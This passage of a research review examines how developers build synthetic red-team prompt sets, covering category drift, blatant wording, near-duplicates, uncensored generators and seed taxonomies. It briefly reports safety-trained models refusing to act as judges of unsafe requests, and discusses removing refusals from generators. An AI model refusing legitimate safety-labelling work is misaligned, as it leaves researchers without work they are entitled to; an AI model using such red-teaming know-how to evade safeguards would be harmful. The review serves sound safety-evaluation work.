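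By the indices above, this set is perfectly balanced across categories, with 44 effective categories out of 44 and no divergence from equal shares. But it is deliberately unbalanced in explicitness. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers wanted prompts that a model could not answer safely, so their guidelines required a clear unsafe intention. This rule would exclude the question about how long a trader may leave a large order standing.

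Each of the 44 categories has ten prompts, so the mix of prompts also depends on how the taxonomy is divided. Nineteen categories (43% of the prompts) concern crimes and torts, and five (11%) concern hate speech. With ten prompts per category, a single answer changes a model's score for that category by ten percentage points.

### Balanced labels, clustered prompts

Kour and colleagues at IBM compared human and synthetic prompts within AttaQ, a single dataset with seven harm labels. For the human prompts, they took the opening messages of successful attacks from the conversations collected by Ganguli and colleagues, and kept the 500 that drew the worst answers.

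A version of the open model Falcon-40B wrote the rest in two ways. For one part, it wrote questions on each label, with a sample question as a guide. For the other, it listed the actions involved in each of 94 offences taken from Wikipedia, then wrote questions about those actions.

The questions written label by label were spread fairly evenly over the seven labels, as expected, but their embeddings formed tight clusters when plotted. The human questions were varied but thinly scattered, and left parts of the plot empty. They leaned heavily toward violence, at least partly because Kour and colleagues had selected the most harmful ones. The questions based on offences filled the middle of the plot densely but missed harms that are not crimes, such as helping someone hide an affair.

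A developer who looked only at the seven labels would have ranked the clustered part first. The sample questions may have caused much of the clustering, since a model given an example tends to write similar questions. But the clustered part had an advantage, because some of its clusters lay at the edges of the space, where the other parts had little data.

The comparison involves one generator from 2023, and Kour and colleagues judged coverage from a plot without quantifying it. They also report that the model refused to write about some crimes, so the set may lack the most severe ones.

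### Trigger words and near-copies

*Intent Laundering* is the most detailed study of explicitness in published datasets. It lists the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and reports an unusual number of "triggering cues", its term for expressions that openly signal harm. These include words that sound bad in any context, such as "steal", and phrases that suggest wrongdoing even though their individual words are harmless, such as "without getting caught".

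According to *Intent Laundering*, even barely competent attackers rarely use such blatant wording. That is plausible, but the word lists include no real malicious requests for comparison. They also do not give the share of prompts that contain a listed phrase, which a developer would need to measure explicitness drift. The lists do show that blatant wording dominates two of the field's most used tests. This matters because target models refuse far fewer requests once that wording is removed.

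The same study measured repetition by counting a prompt as unique if no other prompt in its set was too similar to it. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of math problems. HarmBench, which people wrote, had 84% unique prompts, but still had over four times as many duplicates as the GSM8K sample it was compared with.

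This comparison suggests that repetition is a bigger problem in the synthetic set, while both sets contribute to the uneven pool of Xie and colleagues. The two sets also differ in age, purpose and editing, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of using a generator.

*Intent Laundering* excludes topic diversity from its analysis on the grounds that most developers already handle it well. That claim is hard to reconcile with the SORRY-Bench figures unless diversity only means that many topics appear at least once. A dataset can cover every topic and still have most of its prompts in a few.

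### Rebalancing a large corpus

With enough data, a developer can fix the category shares by discarding prompts. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Ant Group did this to train a safety classifier. They gathered 1,918,565 prompts and responses from existing sources, and the language model GLM-5.1 gave each one an intent, a risk category and a safety label.

A text stayed in the corpus if its new safety label matched the original. If not, GLM-5.1 judged it three more times. If those three judgements agreed on a new label, experts either confirmed that label or removed the text. If the judgements were split, the text stayed with the label "borderline". This left 1,121,574 texts, or 58%.

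They then sampled from the texts that had passed the quality checks to get about 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline texts. They also limited the largest of the nine risk categories so that rarer ones, such as politically sensitive content, would not disappear. This balancing removed about 310,000 texts and left a final corpus of 811,897.

The borderline label is a good idea because it keeps texts whose classification is disputed, whereas the filters discussed earlier delete prompts when models fail to recognise their harm. The final corpus contains 44,763 borderline texts. The procedure still misses some subtle harm, because a text goes straight into the safe group if its original label and GLM-5.1's classification are both wrongly "safe".

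Liu, Miao and colleagues chart the final mix of risk categories but give no figures for the mix before balancing, so the size of the correction is unknown. Sampling also cannot create prompts, so a category with 500 texts in the raw data will have at most 500 afterwards, with whatever clichés they contain. A corpus balanced by risk category can still be unbalanced in other respects. In this one, only 1.35% of the texts have the intent label "attack", which marks unsafe prompts that use some technique to get around a model's safeguards.

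### When the labeller misfiles subtle prompts

Most of these measurements depend on a model to label the prompts, and its mistakes are likely to be on the subtle ones. Under SORRY-Bench's instructions, GPT-4 had to choose "others" whenever a request was neutral or unclear. It could easily have given that label to the question about leaving a large order standing. It could also have labeled the question as financial advice, which the taxonomy lists separately from financial crimes.

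Suppose a set contains 100 blatant and 100 subtle prompts on market manipulation, as planned. If the labeller recognises 95 of the blatant prompts and 60 of the subtle ones, the developer will count 155 prompts, of which 39% are subtle. The category will look smaller and more blatant than planned, even though no prompts have drifted.

Labelling mistakes can also hide drift. Suppose instead that the set has 1,000 prompts on fraud and only 20 on market manipulation. If the labeller files 2% of the fraud prompts under market manipulation, the count for that category doubles to 40, while the count for fraud falls only to 980. A small error rate in a large category can therefore greatly inflate the counts for scarce categories, which are the ones the developer most needs to measure.

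A safety-trained model may refuse to label prompts. Xie and colleagues tested models as judges of whether a response complied with an unsafe request. When they asked the small model Llama-3-8B to reason step by step, its agreement with people was −50.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. They attribute this to its safety training, which made it respond to the unsafe request without giving a verdict. After further training on human judgements, it scored 80.8. Sorting prompts by category is a different task, but it also requires the model to read unsafe requests.

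A developer can correct for misfiling by having people check a random sample of the prompts filed under each label, including "others". If *oⱼ* is the share of the set that the labeller filed under *j*, and *cᵢⱼ* is the fraction of those prompts that really belong in category *i*, then the corrected share is

*sᵢ* = Σⱼ *cᵢⱼoⱼ*

The same correction works for explicitness labels, but it needs human judgements of the label being corrected. The 7,040 human labels behind SORRY-Bench record whether models complied with requests, and the experts for *DT-Guard* checked safety labels, so neither measured how often prompts were in the wrong harm category. Kour and colleagues reviewed their category labels using software that flags likely mistakes. For specialist harms, reviewers also need to know the field.

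## Does a generator without refusal training solve the problem?

A generator that does not refuse can write prompts for harm categories where a safety-trained generator produces too few. It does much less to reduce blatant and repetitive prompts, which have other causes.

A large developer can use its own helpful-only model for this. Most outsiders have to download an uncensored model, usually one that someone has retrained or altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, reports that the number of these models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has grown significantly.

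### What changes when refusals stop

Removing refusals raises *g*, the fraction of requests for which the generator writes a prompt, but not *k*, the fraction of those prompts that the filters keep. The table splits the yields from the earlier five-category example into *g* and *k*, again with invented numbers, and then sets every *g* to 1.

| Category | *g* with refusals | *k* | Share with refusals | Share without refusals |
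|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 33% | 25% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.80 | 30% | 23% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.75 | 22% | 21% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.60 | 11% | 17% |
| E | 0.2 | 0.50 | 4% | 14% |

Category E grows from 20 prompts to 100, and the developer needs 400 requests instead of 2,000 to get 200 prompts in that category. The effective number of categories rises from 4.17 to 4.90 out of 5. The filters cause all the remaining unevenness.

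The gain within a category is smaller. If the generator in the earlier example wrote all 100 blatant prompts and all 100 subtle ones, the judge would keep 95 of the blatant prompts and 40 of the subtle ones. The subtle share would rise from 22% to 30%, still far below the planned 50%.

Even these figures assume that the extra prompts are useful. A generator that can write only a few stock questions about market manipulation will just repeat them more often once it stops refusing.

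Stock examples would probably persist without refusal training, because a helpful-only model trained on people's ratings still learns the preference for familiar text that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* identifies as the cause of mode collapse. An uncensored model made from an ordinary assistant probably inherits the same preference.

Models also write less varied text than people when there is nothing to refuse. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared people's written answers to ordinary questions with answers from twelve models. The human answers scored 89.15 and the models' answers 79.60 on a 100-point measure where a higher score means less overlap in wording between answers. The models' vocabulary also grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. The human answers were only slightly more varied in meaning (0.97 versus 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1), perhaps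 because people and models were answering the same questions. The models' answers were also about three times as long, which may account for some of the overlap in wording.

### Toxic text from models that do not refuse

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, looked for the same narrowing in harmful text. They asked whether language models could write the toxic half of the toxic and neutral sentence pairs used to train a detoxifier, a model that rewrites abusive text politely. They suppressed refusals in five open models (two sizes of Llama 3, two of Qwen3 and one of Cogito v1).

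Each model wrote toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a human-made set of toxic and neutral sentence pairs, and of negative film reviews from SST-2. The instruction asked for profanity if possible and included a few examples. The researchers chose a sampling method meant to increase variety. They then trained the same small model to detoxify text, separately on each of the ten synthetic sets and on the human pairs, and tested all eleven detoxifiers on human-written ParaDetox sentences. The joint score combines toxicity removal, preservation of meaning and fluency.

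| Source text | Generator | Distinct insults in training set | Toxicity removal | Meaning kept | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | none | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B | 293 | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.451 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.455 |
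| ParaDetox | Cogito 8B | 310 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.459 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.322 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 70B | 326 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.349 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.338 |
| SST-2 | Cogito 8B | 371 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.334 |

Every detoxifier trained on synthetic text scored below the one trained on human text, the best by about 5% and the worst by about a third. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the synthetic text's narrow vocabulary. The human text contained 390 distinct insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3 32B used one expletive 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human text appeared 6,080 times.

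Some of that gap is due to volume. The instruction had asked for profanity, and the five most common terms appear about 27,800 times in the Qwen3 32B text and 14,500 times in the human text. The top term makes up 56% of the Qwen total, 42% of the human total and 41% of the Llama 3 8B total, so by this measure Llama's swearing was no more repetitive than people's.

The link between vocabulary and performance is also weaker than the researchers claim. The SST-2 sets had more distinct insults on average than the ParaDetox sets (360 against 326) but much lower joint scores (0.341 against 0.445). Across all ten synthetic sets, the correlation between distinct insults and joint score is about −0.6, though their explanation implies a positive one, and among the five ParaDetox sets there is almost no correlation. The SST-2 detoxifiers removed toxicity as well as the others but lost more of the meaning,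 and the researchers note that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorts it. A narrow vocabulary might explain the smaller gap between the ParaDetox sets and the human baseline, but it does not explain the worst scores.

They also had GPT-4.1 compare the detoxifiers' outputs, under the heading of human evaluation. It chose the detoxifier trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the low end of that range is close to chance.

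The experiment lacks a control, since none of the five models wrote a set with its refusals intact. It shows that models can fall short of people even when they don't refuse, but not whether suppressing refusals made the text more or less varied. The models also wrote toxic sentences rather than red-team prompts, and they never had to come up with a harm because the source sentence had already fixed the topic.

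### Blatant requests from uncensored models

AdvBench is a better test in that respect. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, the uncensored model Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored wrote its harmful instructions. The researchers wrote 50 instructions by hand. In each round, they showed the model five of these at random and asked for ten new ones.

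AdvBench contains the trigger words and near-copies described earlier, even though its generator was chosen for not refusing. Identical instructions are unlikely to explain the repetition, because two random draws of five examples from 50 have an average of only 0.5 examples in common. But the handwritten examples may have been blunt and similar, and a model that receives five blunt examples will probably write another. AdvBench therefore shows that removing refusals isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the model or the examples made the prompts blatant and repetitive.

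*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* describes a similar effort but doesn't mention handwritten examples. A small uncensored model, with seven billion parameters, wrote 100 questions in each of ten categories. The researchers asked for unique questions but still had to remove near-copies, along with unrealistic or nonsensical questions. They kept exactly 50 per category, which was probably a target, so we can't conclude that half the questions were bad.

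The same model then wrote five answers to each question, or 250 per category, and the researchers kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation system flagged as harmful. This filter kept 225 answers giving self-harm instructions and 220 with sexual content, but only 53 with harassment and 46 with threatening harassment. The combined share of the three self-harm categories, out of ten in total, rose from a planned 30% to 43%, while that of the two harassment categories fell from 20% to 7%.

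If the published counts list each answer under the category it was written for, this is a clear case of category drift from an uncensored generator, although it involves answers rather than prompts. Either the model wrote mild harassment or the moderation system failed to recognise the harassment, and a more willing generator would fix neither problem.

### Does real text restore the variety?

Two studies report better results, and in both of them people had written the harmful text that the model worked from.

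*ToxiLab* trained Mistral further on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts that people had labelled, which reportedly made its output more varied and subtle. The supporting numbers are indirect because they measure the performance of a small classifier trained with the help of the generated text. They are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed harms and false alarms.

| Harm | Mistral before training | After five passes over mixed data |
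|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Attacks on public figures | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.541 |

Most of the improvement is in one category. The mixed data contained real examples of hate speech, violence and sexual content but not self-harm, and training on it did little for self-harm. Training on hate speech alone gave worse results for hate speech than no further training, with scores of 0.590 or lower. The weakest category, self-harm, made its biggest gain, to 0.788, when the researchers added harmful examples written by a safety-trained GPT model.

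*ToxiLab* includes the unmodified model for comparison, which Pletenev and colleagues do not. Mistral already produced at least 85% valid hate speech before the extra training, so it had few refusals to remove, and the improvement in that category probably came from the training examples. There is no such figure for sexual content, where the gain was largest. The training also caused problems, including duplicated text and phrases that the model seemed to have memorised.

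The other favourable result comes from the rewritten 4chan posts. The researchers took the 184 posts that stayed harmful after uncensored models rewrote them, and gave both the original and the rewrite of each to nine target models. They set each model nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising the text, and counted how many led to harmful output. The counts for originals and rewrites did not differ significantly. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.266 harmful outputs per original post and 3.199 per rewrite, and the largest gap for any target model was under 0.1.

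The test shows that target models respond to a rewrite much as they do to its original, which is useful for a developer who wants to avoid using real posts. It provides little evidence about variety, because each rewrite takes its subject from a post that a person wrote. A set of 184 different posts will therefore give 184 reasonably different rewrites, whatever the generator's tendencies.

Grounding in real text is a plausible explanation for why models did well when people supplied the harmful content and worse when the models had to supply it themselves. Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work by their own group that fits this pattern. In that work, people wrote the toxic half of each pair and a model wrote the neutral half. Detoxifiers trained on those pairs did about as well as ones trained on fully human data.

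The source text also mattered more than the generator in their experiment. Switching from SST-2 to ParaDetox raised the average joint score by about 0.10, while the best and worst generators given the same source differed by at most 0.04. But ParaDetox had an unfair advantage because the test sentences also came from it.

This doesn't prove the explanation, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. A fair test would give the same generator the same instructions with and without refusals, and with and without real examples. Grounding also requires suitable text. Posts from 4chan can supply hate speech, but probably not questions about how long a trader may leave an order standing.

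### What developers report doing

Anthropic used a helpful-only model for *Constitutional Classifiers*. The model wrote queries across all the categories in the company's written rules, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains in a footnote that such models suit this work because they give unrestricted responses. That reason concerns their willingness to respond, and the paper does not claim that they write more varied prompts.

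The researchers took two further steps, which suggests that the helpful-only model was not sufficient by itself. They used another language model to filter out "inadvertent refusals", so some refusals still occurred. They also translated, paraphrased and otherwise altered the synthetic texts to improve diversity and coverage. These changes vary the wording but preserve the meaning, so they don't add new harms. For example, translating English texts into French won't produce a question about fraud if none of the English texts contains one.

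*HaloGuard 1.0* relied on filters when translating its English prompts into other languages. It used several widely available models, including versions of Qwen and Grok, and reports that they typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a given language, with higher rates for languages that have little training data. If two languages received equal numbers of requests, and the models refused 5% in one and 20% in the other, the first would end up with 54% of the harmful prompts and the second with 46%. This imbalance is real but small compared with the imbalances that filters can cause.

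Unnoticed refusals caused a different problem. A model once refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English phrases let the refusal into the set with the label "harmless". The developers replaced that filter with one that compares meanings across languages. They also had a model check whether each harmful translation kept the intent of the original and reject those that softened the request. For Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched the check off for several African languages and sent prompts in those languages to a model that had proved willing to handle sensitive content.

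To make their English prompts less clean and explicit, they gave the generator existing prompts to imitate in tone, length and vocabulary. This again grounds the output in real text, but only partly. GPT-4 wrote some of the requests in WildGuard, the largest source they list, with 49,550 records. A generator that imitates those requests may pick up GPT-4's habits.

In recent work, Anthropic used a helpful-only model it had available, while *The Safety Operator* and *WILDGUARD* got harmful prompts from Claude and GPT-4. No developer discussed here reports comparing prompts written for the same categories by helpful-only and safety-trained versions of the same model, which would settle the question.

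### The costs of a generator that never refuses

For outsiders, the main drawback is likely to be lower-quality prompts. The uncensored models that wrote AdvBench and the 1,000 questions had 30 billion and seven billion parameters, and models of that size generally have less knowledge than the best safety-trained ones. This matters most for harms that require specialist knowledge. In category D above, a generator that never refused would double *g* from 0.5 to 1, but if its prompts were vague or mistaken enough to halve *k* from 0.6 to 0.3, the yield would stay at 30%.

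Larger models don't always write better text. In the experiment by Pletenev and colleagues, the larger Llama and Qwen models beat the smaller ones on ParaDetox, but the larger Qwen model did slightly worse on SST-2.

Mixing generators may be an easier way to get some variety. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama models on text from either one model or four. Training on four sources narrowed the models' output less than training on one, and left them better at predicting human text. The result is only suggestive for red-team prompts, because the training data was harmless and four generators that share the same stock examples of fraud would still repeat them.

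Misuse is a bigger concern when developers make a new generator than when they download an existing one, because anyone can already get the public uncensored models. A developer who removes refusals from a stronger model, or trains it on toxic text as in *ToxiLab*, creates a model that outsiders might want to steal. *ToxiLab* reports restricting access to its trained models for this reason.

These drawbacks are a reason to start with a safety-trained generator, count its refusals and diluted prompts by category, and use a less restricted generator only for the categories where the first falls short. A developer who counts only refusals will miss part of the shortfall.

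The output also needs protection. A list of harmful questions is usually less dangerous than a set of detailed answers, but classifier training often requires both. Deleting bad records from the finished set does not always remove every copy. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps rejected and rewritten records in audit logs for studying failures, which is good practice for finding drift, but the logs then need protection too.

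Some categories stay empty no matter what the generator can write. The 1,000 questions exclude child sexual abuse material because the researchers feared that someone would misuse it.

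## What does a seed taxonomy repair, and what does it leave?

Even a generator that never refuses will keep writing about the harms it most readily produces. With a seed taxonomy, the developer lists the topics beforehand and requests a set number of prompts on each. This repairs most category drift, provided the developer counts the prompts that survive filtering and not just the ones requested. It does less to reduce blatant wording, and it cannot add harms that are missing from the list.

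### Building the list and filling it

The developer first collects categories from documents that already list harms, such as AI companies' usage policies, criminal codes or incident databases. The developer then splits each category into leaf topics, the narrowest headings in the taxonomy. Under market manipulation, these might include spoofing, false rumours about a company, and sham trades in which one person is both buyer and seller.

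Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, started with a small taxonomy of ten categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They had a language model write ten topics for each category, removed duplicates, and had the same model write instructions on each remaining topic, guided by ten sample instructions, one per category. The whole method, including the answers to those instructions, needed fewer than 50 human annotations, which suggests that using a small taxonomy takes little human work.

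Topics control only what a prompt is about. The developer can also control its form by combining each topic with attributes, such as who is asking, what kind of answer they want, and how openly they state their purpose. One combination might produce a veiled request for an explanation of spoofing, and another might produce an open request for a plan.

A taxonomy with 12 categories, 10 leaf topics in each, 4 request types and 3 levels of explicitness has 1,440 combinations, so a set of 10,000 prompts has about seven for each. Adding five user roles would raise the number of combinations to 7,200 and leave about 1.4 prompts for each. Seven prompts are too few to test how a target model handles one combination, but the larger groupings are still usable, with about 83 prompts per leaf topic, 833 per category and 3,333 per level of explicitness.

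The developer then sets a quota for each combination to match the chosen reference distribution. A quota of seven is met only when seven prompts have been kept. The table shows what happens if the developer instead requests seven prompts for a combination and then moves on.

| Yield | Prompts kept, on average | Chance that none survive | Requests needed, on average, to keep seven |
|---|---|---|---|
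| 0.9 | 6.3 | almost zero | 8 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.2% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 8% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 48% | 70 |

A category with a yield of 0.1 would have almost half of its 120 combinations empty, even though the developer requested the same number of prompts for each.

Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for computer code about eating disorders. If the developer leaves them in, the generator will write something strained or off-topic to fill the quota. If a fifth of the 1,440 combinations are like this, removing them leaves 1,152, with eight or nine prompts each. Some categories will lose more combinations than others, so the developer has to recalculate the quotas to keep the categories in proportion.

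Last, the developer audits the finished prompts by labeling them, counting them by combination and requesting more where the count is short. People or a different model should do the labeling, since the generator may have written a blatant prompt where the plan called for a veiled one. Deniz and colleagues use a similar loop for *SSP-Bench*. After each round, their generator receives the results by category and proposes unexplored subtopics. However, their loop looks for prompts of a suitable difficulty and does not try to fill quotas.

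### Lists of crimes and trees of topics

Kour and colleagues used an outside list of 94 offences. Their generator broke each offence down into about eight actions, or roughly 750 in all before the team removed some that were too alike. These actions gave the generator something more concrete to write about than a legal term like "intimidation".

The list also included offences that the researchers would not have thought of. One researcher had not known that secession was a crime, or what apostasy meant. Both examples also show why a developer should edit a borrowed list. Apostasy, the abandonment of a religion, is a crime in some countries and a protected freedom in others, and few developers would want a model to refuse questions about it.

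The questions based on the list were also unevenly distributed. They fell mainly under violence, deception and harmful information, because many of the listed offences involve these. Without quotas, an imbalance in the seed list carries over to the prompts.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) at Enkrypt AI built a much larger taxonomy in *SAGE-RT*. They started from an existing one with six categories and 32 subcategories, which put many niche harms into subcategories labelled "other". That label gives a generator no specific harm to write about, so they had a language model write 320 leaf topics.

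They then had a model write longer texts about each leaf topic, such as blog posts and articles, and had another model write nine types of requests based on these texts. They hoped the longer texts would include steps and side issues missing from the taxonomy. The finished set has 51,000 pairs of prompts and responses and, by their count, covers more than 1,500 topics. That averages about 159 prompts per leaf topic, or 18 of each request type per leaf topic.

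Kumar and colleagues present their method as an improvement on AART, which dates from 2023. In their description of AART, a model lists topics, task formats (such as emails or memos) and demographic groups. A person chooses the final lists, and a template combines one entry from each into a prompt. They argue that the results suffer from mode collapse, repeating the same task formats and opening phrases. They also criticize the prompts for stating the supplied context plainly and not extending to related topics.

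If they are right, a developer can fill every combination in a grid and still have thousands of similar prompts. However, they were promoting a rival method, and their own evidence of variety is weak. They plot a sample of their prompts by meaning and note that the nine request types form separate clusters. The clusters show that a coding task differs from a story, as they had requested, but not that the 159 prompts on one leaf topic describe different harms.

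Kumar and colleagues' test results also show how much a score can depend on the taxonomy. They gave each target model 3,000 prompts and counted a category as a failure if even one prompt in it drew a harmful response. By this measure, Llama 3 8B failed in all six categories, 91% of the subcategories and 21% of the leaf topics. A model that complied with a random 2% of the prompts would get similar scores of about 100%, 85% and 20%, because each category has 500 prompts, while subcategories average only 94 and leaf topics 11. That model's attack success rate, measured as a share of prompts, would be 2% however finely the developer divided the categories. Kumar and colleagues did not report whether training a model on the set made it safer.

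### What a model leaves out until someone asks

The best evidence that supplying topics matters comes from *HarmProfile*, a collection of more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 language models. Each record includes a query that the model wrote, but the analysis concerns the harmful content, so its findings apply to sets of harmful prompts only by analogy.

The researchers named a subcategory of harm and let the models choose the topics within it. In one subcategory, hate directed at people for attributes such as race or religion, they collected over 5,000 items from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The number of distinct topics rose quickly at first but levelled off at around 3,000 items, after which the model mostly recombined old themes. Grok-4.1-Fast and GLM-5.1 showed the same pattern.

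The researchers also grouped the output of all 23 models into topic clusters, and no model covered more than half of the clusters. The models' coverage only partly overlapped, so a developer who adds a second generator should gain some topics. The share a model covers depends on the clustering method and on how much each model wrote.

To find out whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash had run out of topics or just did not bring them up, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write 100 topics in the same subcategory that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had not covered. Given these topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced valid items for all 100. They conclude that the levelling-off reflects an "elicitation boundary", a limit on what the model brings up by itself, not on what it knows.

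This is strong evidence that seed taxonomies help, at least in this subcategory. The model had left out at least 100 topics that it could write about, and a list was enough to recover them.

The test is weaker evidence about specialist harms. GPT-5.5 supplied the missing topics, so a language model could think of all of them, and models have seen a great deal of text about hate. *HarmProfile* has a subcategory for market manipulation, but the researchers did not repeat the test there, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash might have done worse with 100 topics from a market-surveillance officer. "Valid" is also a fairly low standard. The checks shared by all subcategories covered format, length, labelling and duplication, so a vague or mistaken item could pass them.

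Most prompt sets are also too small to reach the 3,000 prompts per category at which new topics ran out. The set of 10,000 described above has only 833 per category. But the researchers discouraged repetition, so a developer who asks for more prompts without doing so would probably see new topics level off sooner.

In *HarmProfile*, models that users rated as more capable tended to produce more diverse output, with a correlation of 0.55. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the diversity score rose from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest, though not with every increase in size. This is another reason to be wary of small uncensored models, which may write about any topic on a list but add few of their own.

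### Balanced topics, blunt wording

A developer can choose the topics well and still ask for blatant prompts. For each category in *SSP-Bench*, Deniz and colleagues give their generator some existing red-team prompts and short reports of real incidents, and ask it for new requests that involve the same kinds of harm. They also instruct it to phrase each request directly, in one to three sentences, with no role play or hypothetical framing. The answer template has a field for subtlety, already filled in as "direct".

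The instructions give a reason: "Real users type concise requests, not essays." This is a sensible response to the long, tidy prompts that generators tend to write, but it justifies the limit on length better than the demand for directness. The question about when a company requires a second signature is one short sentence, but it does not reveal its purpose. The demand for directness is probably meant to make it clear that a model should refuse.

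The instruction to be direct also wastes some of the information in incident reports. A report can show how someone obtained help without saying what it was for, and a generator given this instruction will turn that into an open request for the same help.

*SSP-Bench* as a whole is less blunt than this instruction suggests. Of its 1,768 prompts, 830 came from this step, and the other 938 are altered versions, which need not be as direct. Two people reviewed 200 of the prompts and disagreed about only a few. Most of these disagreements were about whether a dual-use request was borderline or clearly unsafe, so the test contains some dual-use requests.

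Blunt prompts can also be hard for the target model. Five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, handled fewer than 70% of the prompts safely. This is partly because Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models disagreed, so they left out many that every model would have refused.

Deniz and colleagues do not claim that their categories are balanced, but a developer with perfectly equal categories could give the same instruction to be direct. *SORRY-Bench* did something similar when it required a clear unsafe intention in all 44 of its equally filled categories. In the grid of 1,440 combinations, such an instruction would eliminate two of the three levels of explicitness and leave 480 combinations. The same 10,000 prompts would then average about 21 per combination instead of seven, so the set would look better filled even though it had lost all its subtle prompts.

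### Harms that are not on the list

The harms a taxonomy omits depend largely on its sources. A list of crimes leaves out harms that are legal, and a usage policy leaves out harms its writers never thought of. An incident database contains only harms that someone noticed and reported. The one behind *SSP-Bench* covers incidents involving AI and automation, so it would not include an invoice fraud that a bookkeeper carried out by hand.

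Combining sources helps, but the rule for combining them can cause new omissions. *HarmProfile* compared safety standards, company policies and earlier tests, kept the categories that appeared repeatedly, and merged near-duplicates. This is a good way to find harms that the sources agree on, but it can discard a harm that only one source noticed, which may be the one a developer most needs to add. *HarmProfile* acknowledges that its taxonomy does not cover every harm, and gives culturally specific risks and risks involving media other than text as examples.

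A judge's list of harm categories can have gaps too. Deniz and colleagues checked their results with a second judge, LlamaGuard 4, whose fixed policy has no category for several of the harms they test, including manipulation and harassment. It therefore tended to label responses involving these harms as safe. On average it rated 96% of the target models' responses safe, compared with 75% for the main judge. The missing categories explain only part of the difference, because LlamaGuard 4 was also more lenient in general.

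The judge was rating responses in this case, but a prompt filter with the same gap would discard good prompts about manipulation. If the developer then audited the set using the judge's categories, they would find nothing missing, because manipulation would not be one of them.

To find omissions, a developer needs material from outside the taxonomy. One way is to sort real user requests, or incidents from a source that did not contribute to the list, into the existing categories and label whatever fits nowhere "other". That label is a poor topic to give a generator, but the items under it can show what the taxonomy lacks. If 50 out of 1,000 outside requests end up there, someone can read all 50 in an afternoon and decide whether they call for new categories.

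### Standard examples and repeated ideas

Naming a topic in the instruction can make the resulting prompt blatant. If the instruction names market manipulation and spoofing, the easiest request to write contains those words, which make the harm obvious. Kumar and colleagues made much the same complaint about AART's prompts, which they said stated their context plainly. A developer can check for this problem by counting the prompts that contain the name of the leaf topic they were written for, or a close synonym.

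One remedy is to give the generator a description of a situation without naming the harm. For example, the description could be of a trader who has placed a large order and may want to cancel it, and the generator could write questions the trader might ask. But whoever writes the description must know that the situation matters, and a model that wrote the leaf topics from a category name may not know that.

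Finer topics give the generator more starting points, but it has a limited number of ideas for each one. If it has five distinct ideas for each of the 120 leaf topics in the grid, the 10,000 prompts will contain 600 ideas, each repeated about 17 times. Splitting every leaf topic into three could raise the number of ideas to 1,800 if the new topics do not overlap. Adding five user roles would not raise it if the generator only changes "I am a student" to "I am a trader" and asks the same question.

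Varied wording can hide this repetition. *HarmProfile* scores diversity separately for wording, meaning and topics, and GPT-5.4 Nano scored high on wording but much lower on the other two. A developer who measured only wording overlap would have considered it one of the more varied generators.

There is some evidence that a well-designed process can keep producing new prompts. Deniz and colleagues ran their process three times and found that the average embedding distance from a prompt to the most similar one in another run was 0.41. They treat prompts as near-copies only below 0.05. Their process guards against repetition in several ways, such as excluding subtopics it has already explored and favouring prompts unlike those in existing tests. But the figure is an average over whole sets, so it does not measure how varied the prompts are within one leaf topic.

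Repetition is easiest to find by comparing prompts within each leaf topic. A topic with 83 versions of one question about spoofing makes up less than 1% of a set of 10,000 prompts, too few to have much effect on an average for the whole set.

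## How can subtle and specialist harms be written?

A developer who lists market manipulation as a topic will get prompts about it, but probably not the dull procedural questions that a manipulator would ask. To get those, the developer needs outside knowledge of the field, from sources such as regulations, case reports, codes of ethics or people who work in it. These sources reliably add specialist topics, but they help less with subtle wording, and the harm in the resulting prompts is hard to confirm.

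### Why these prompts are hard to produce

Both the generator and the judge need knowledge of the field. Even an expert judge may be unable to determine whether a subtle request is harmful, because most people who make such a request have an ordinary reason.

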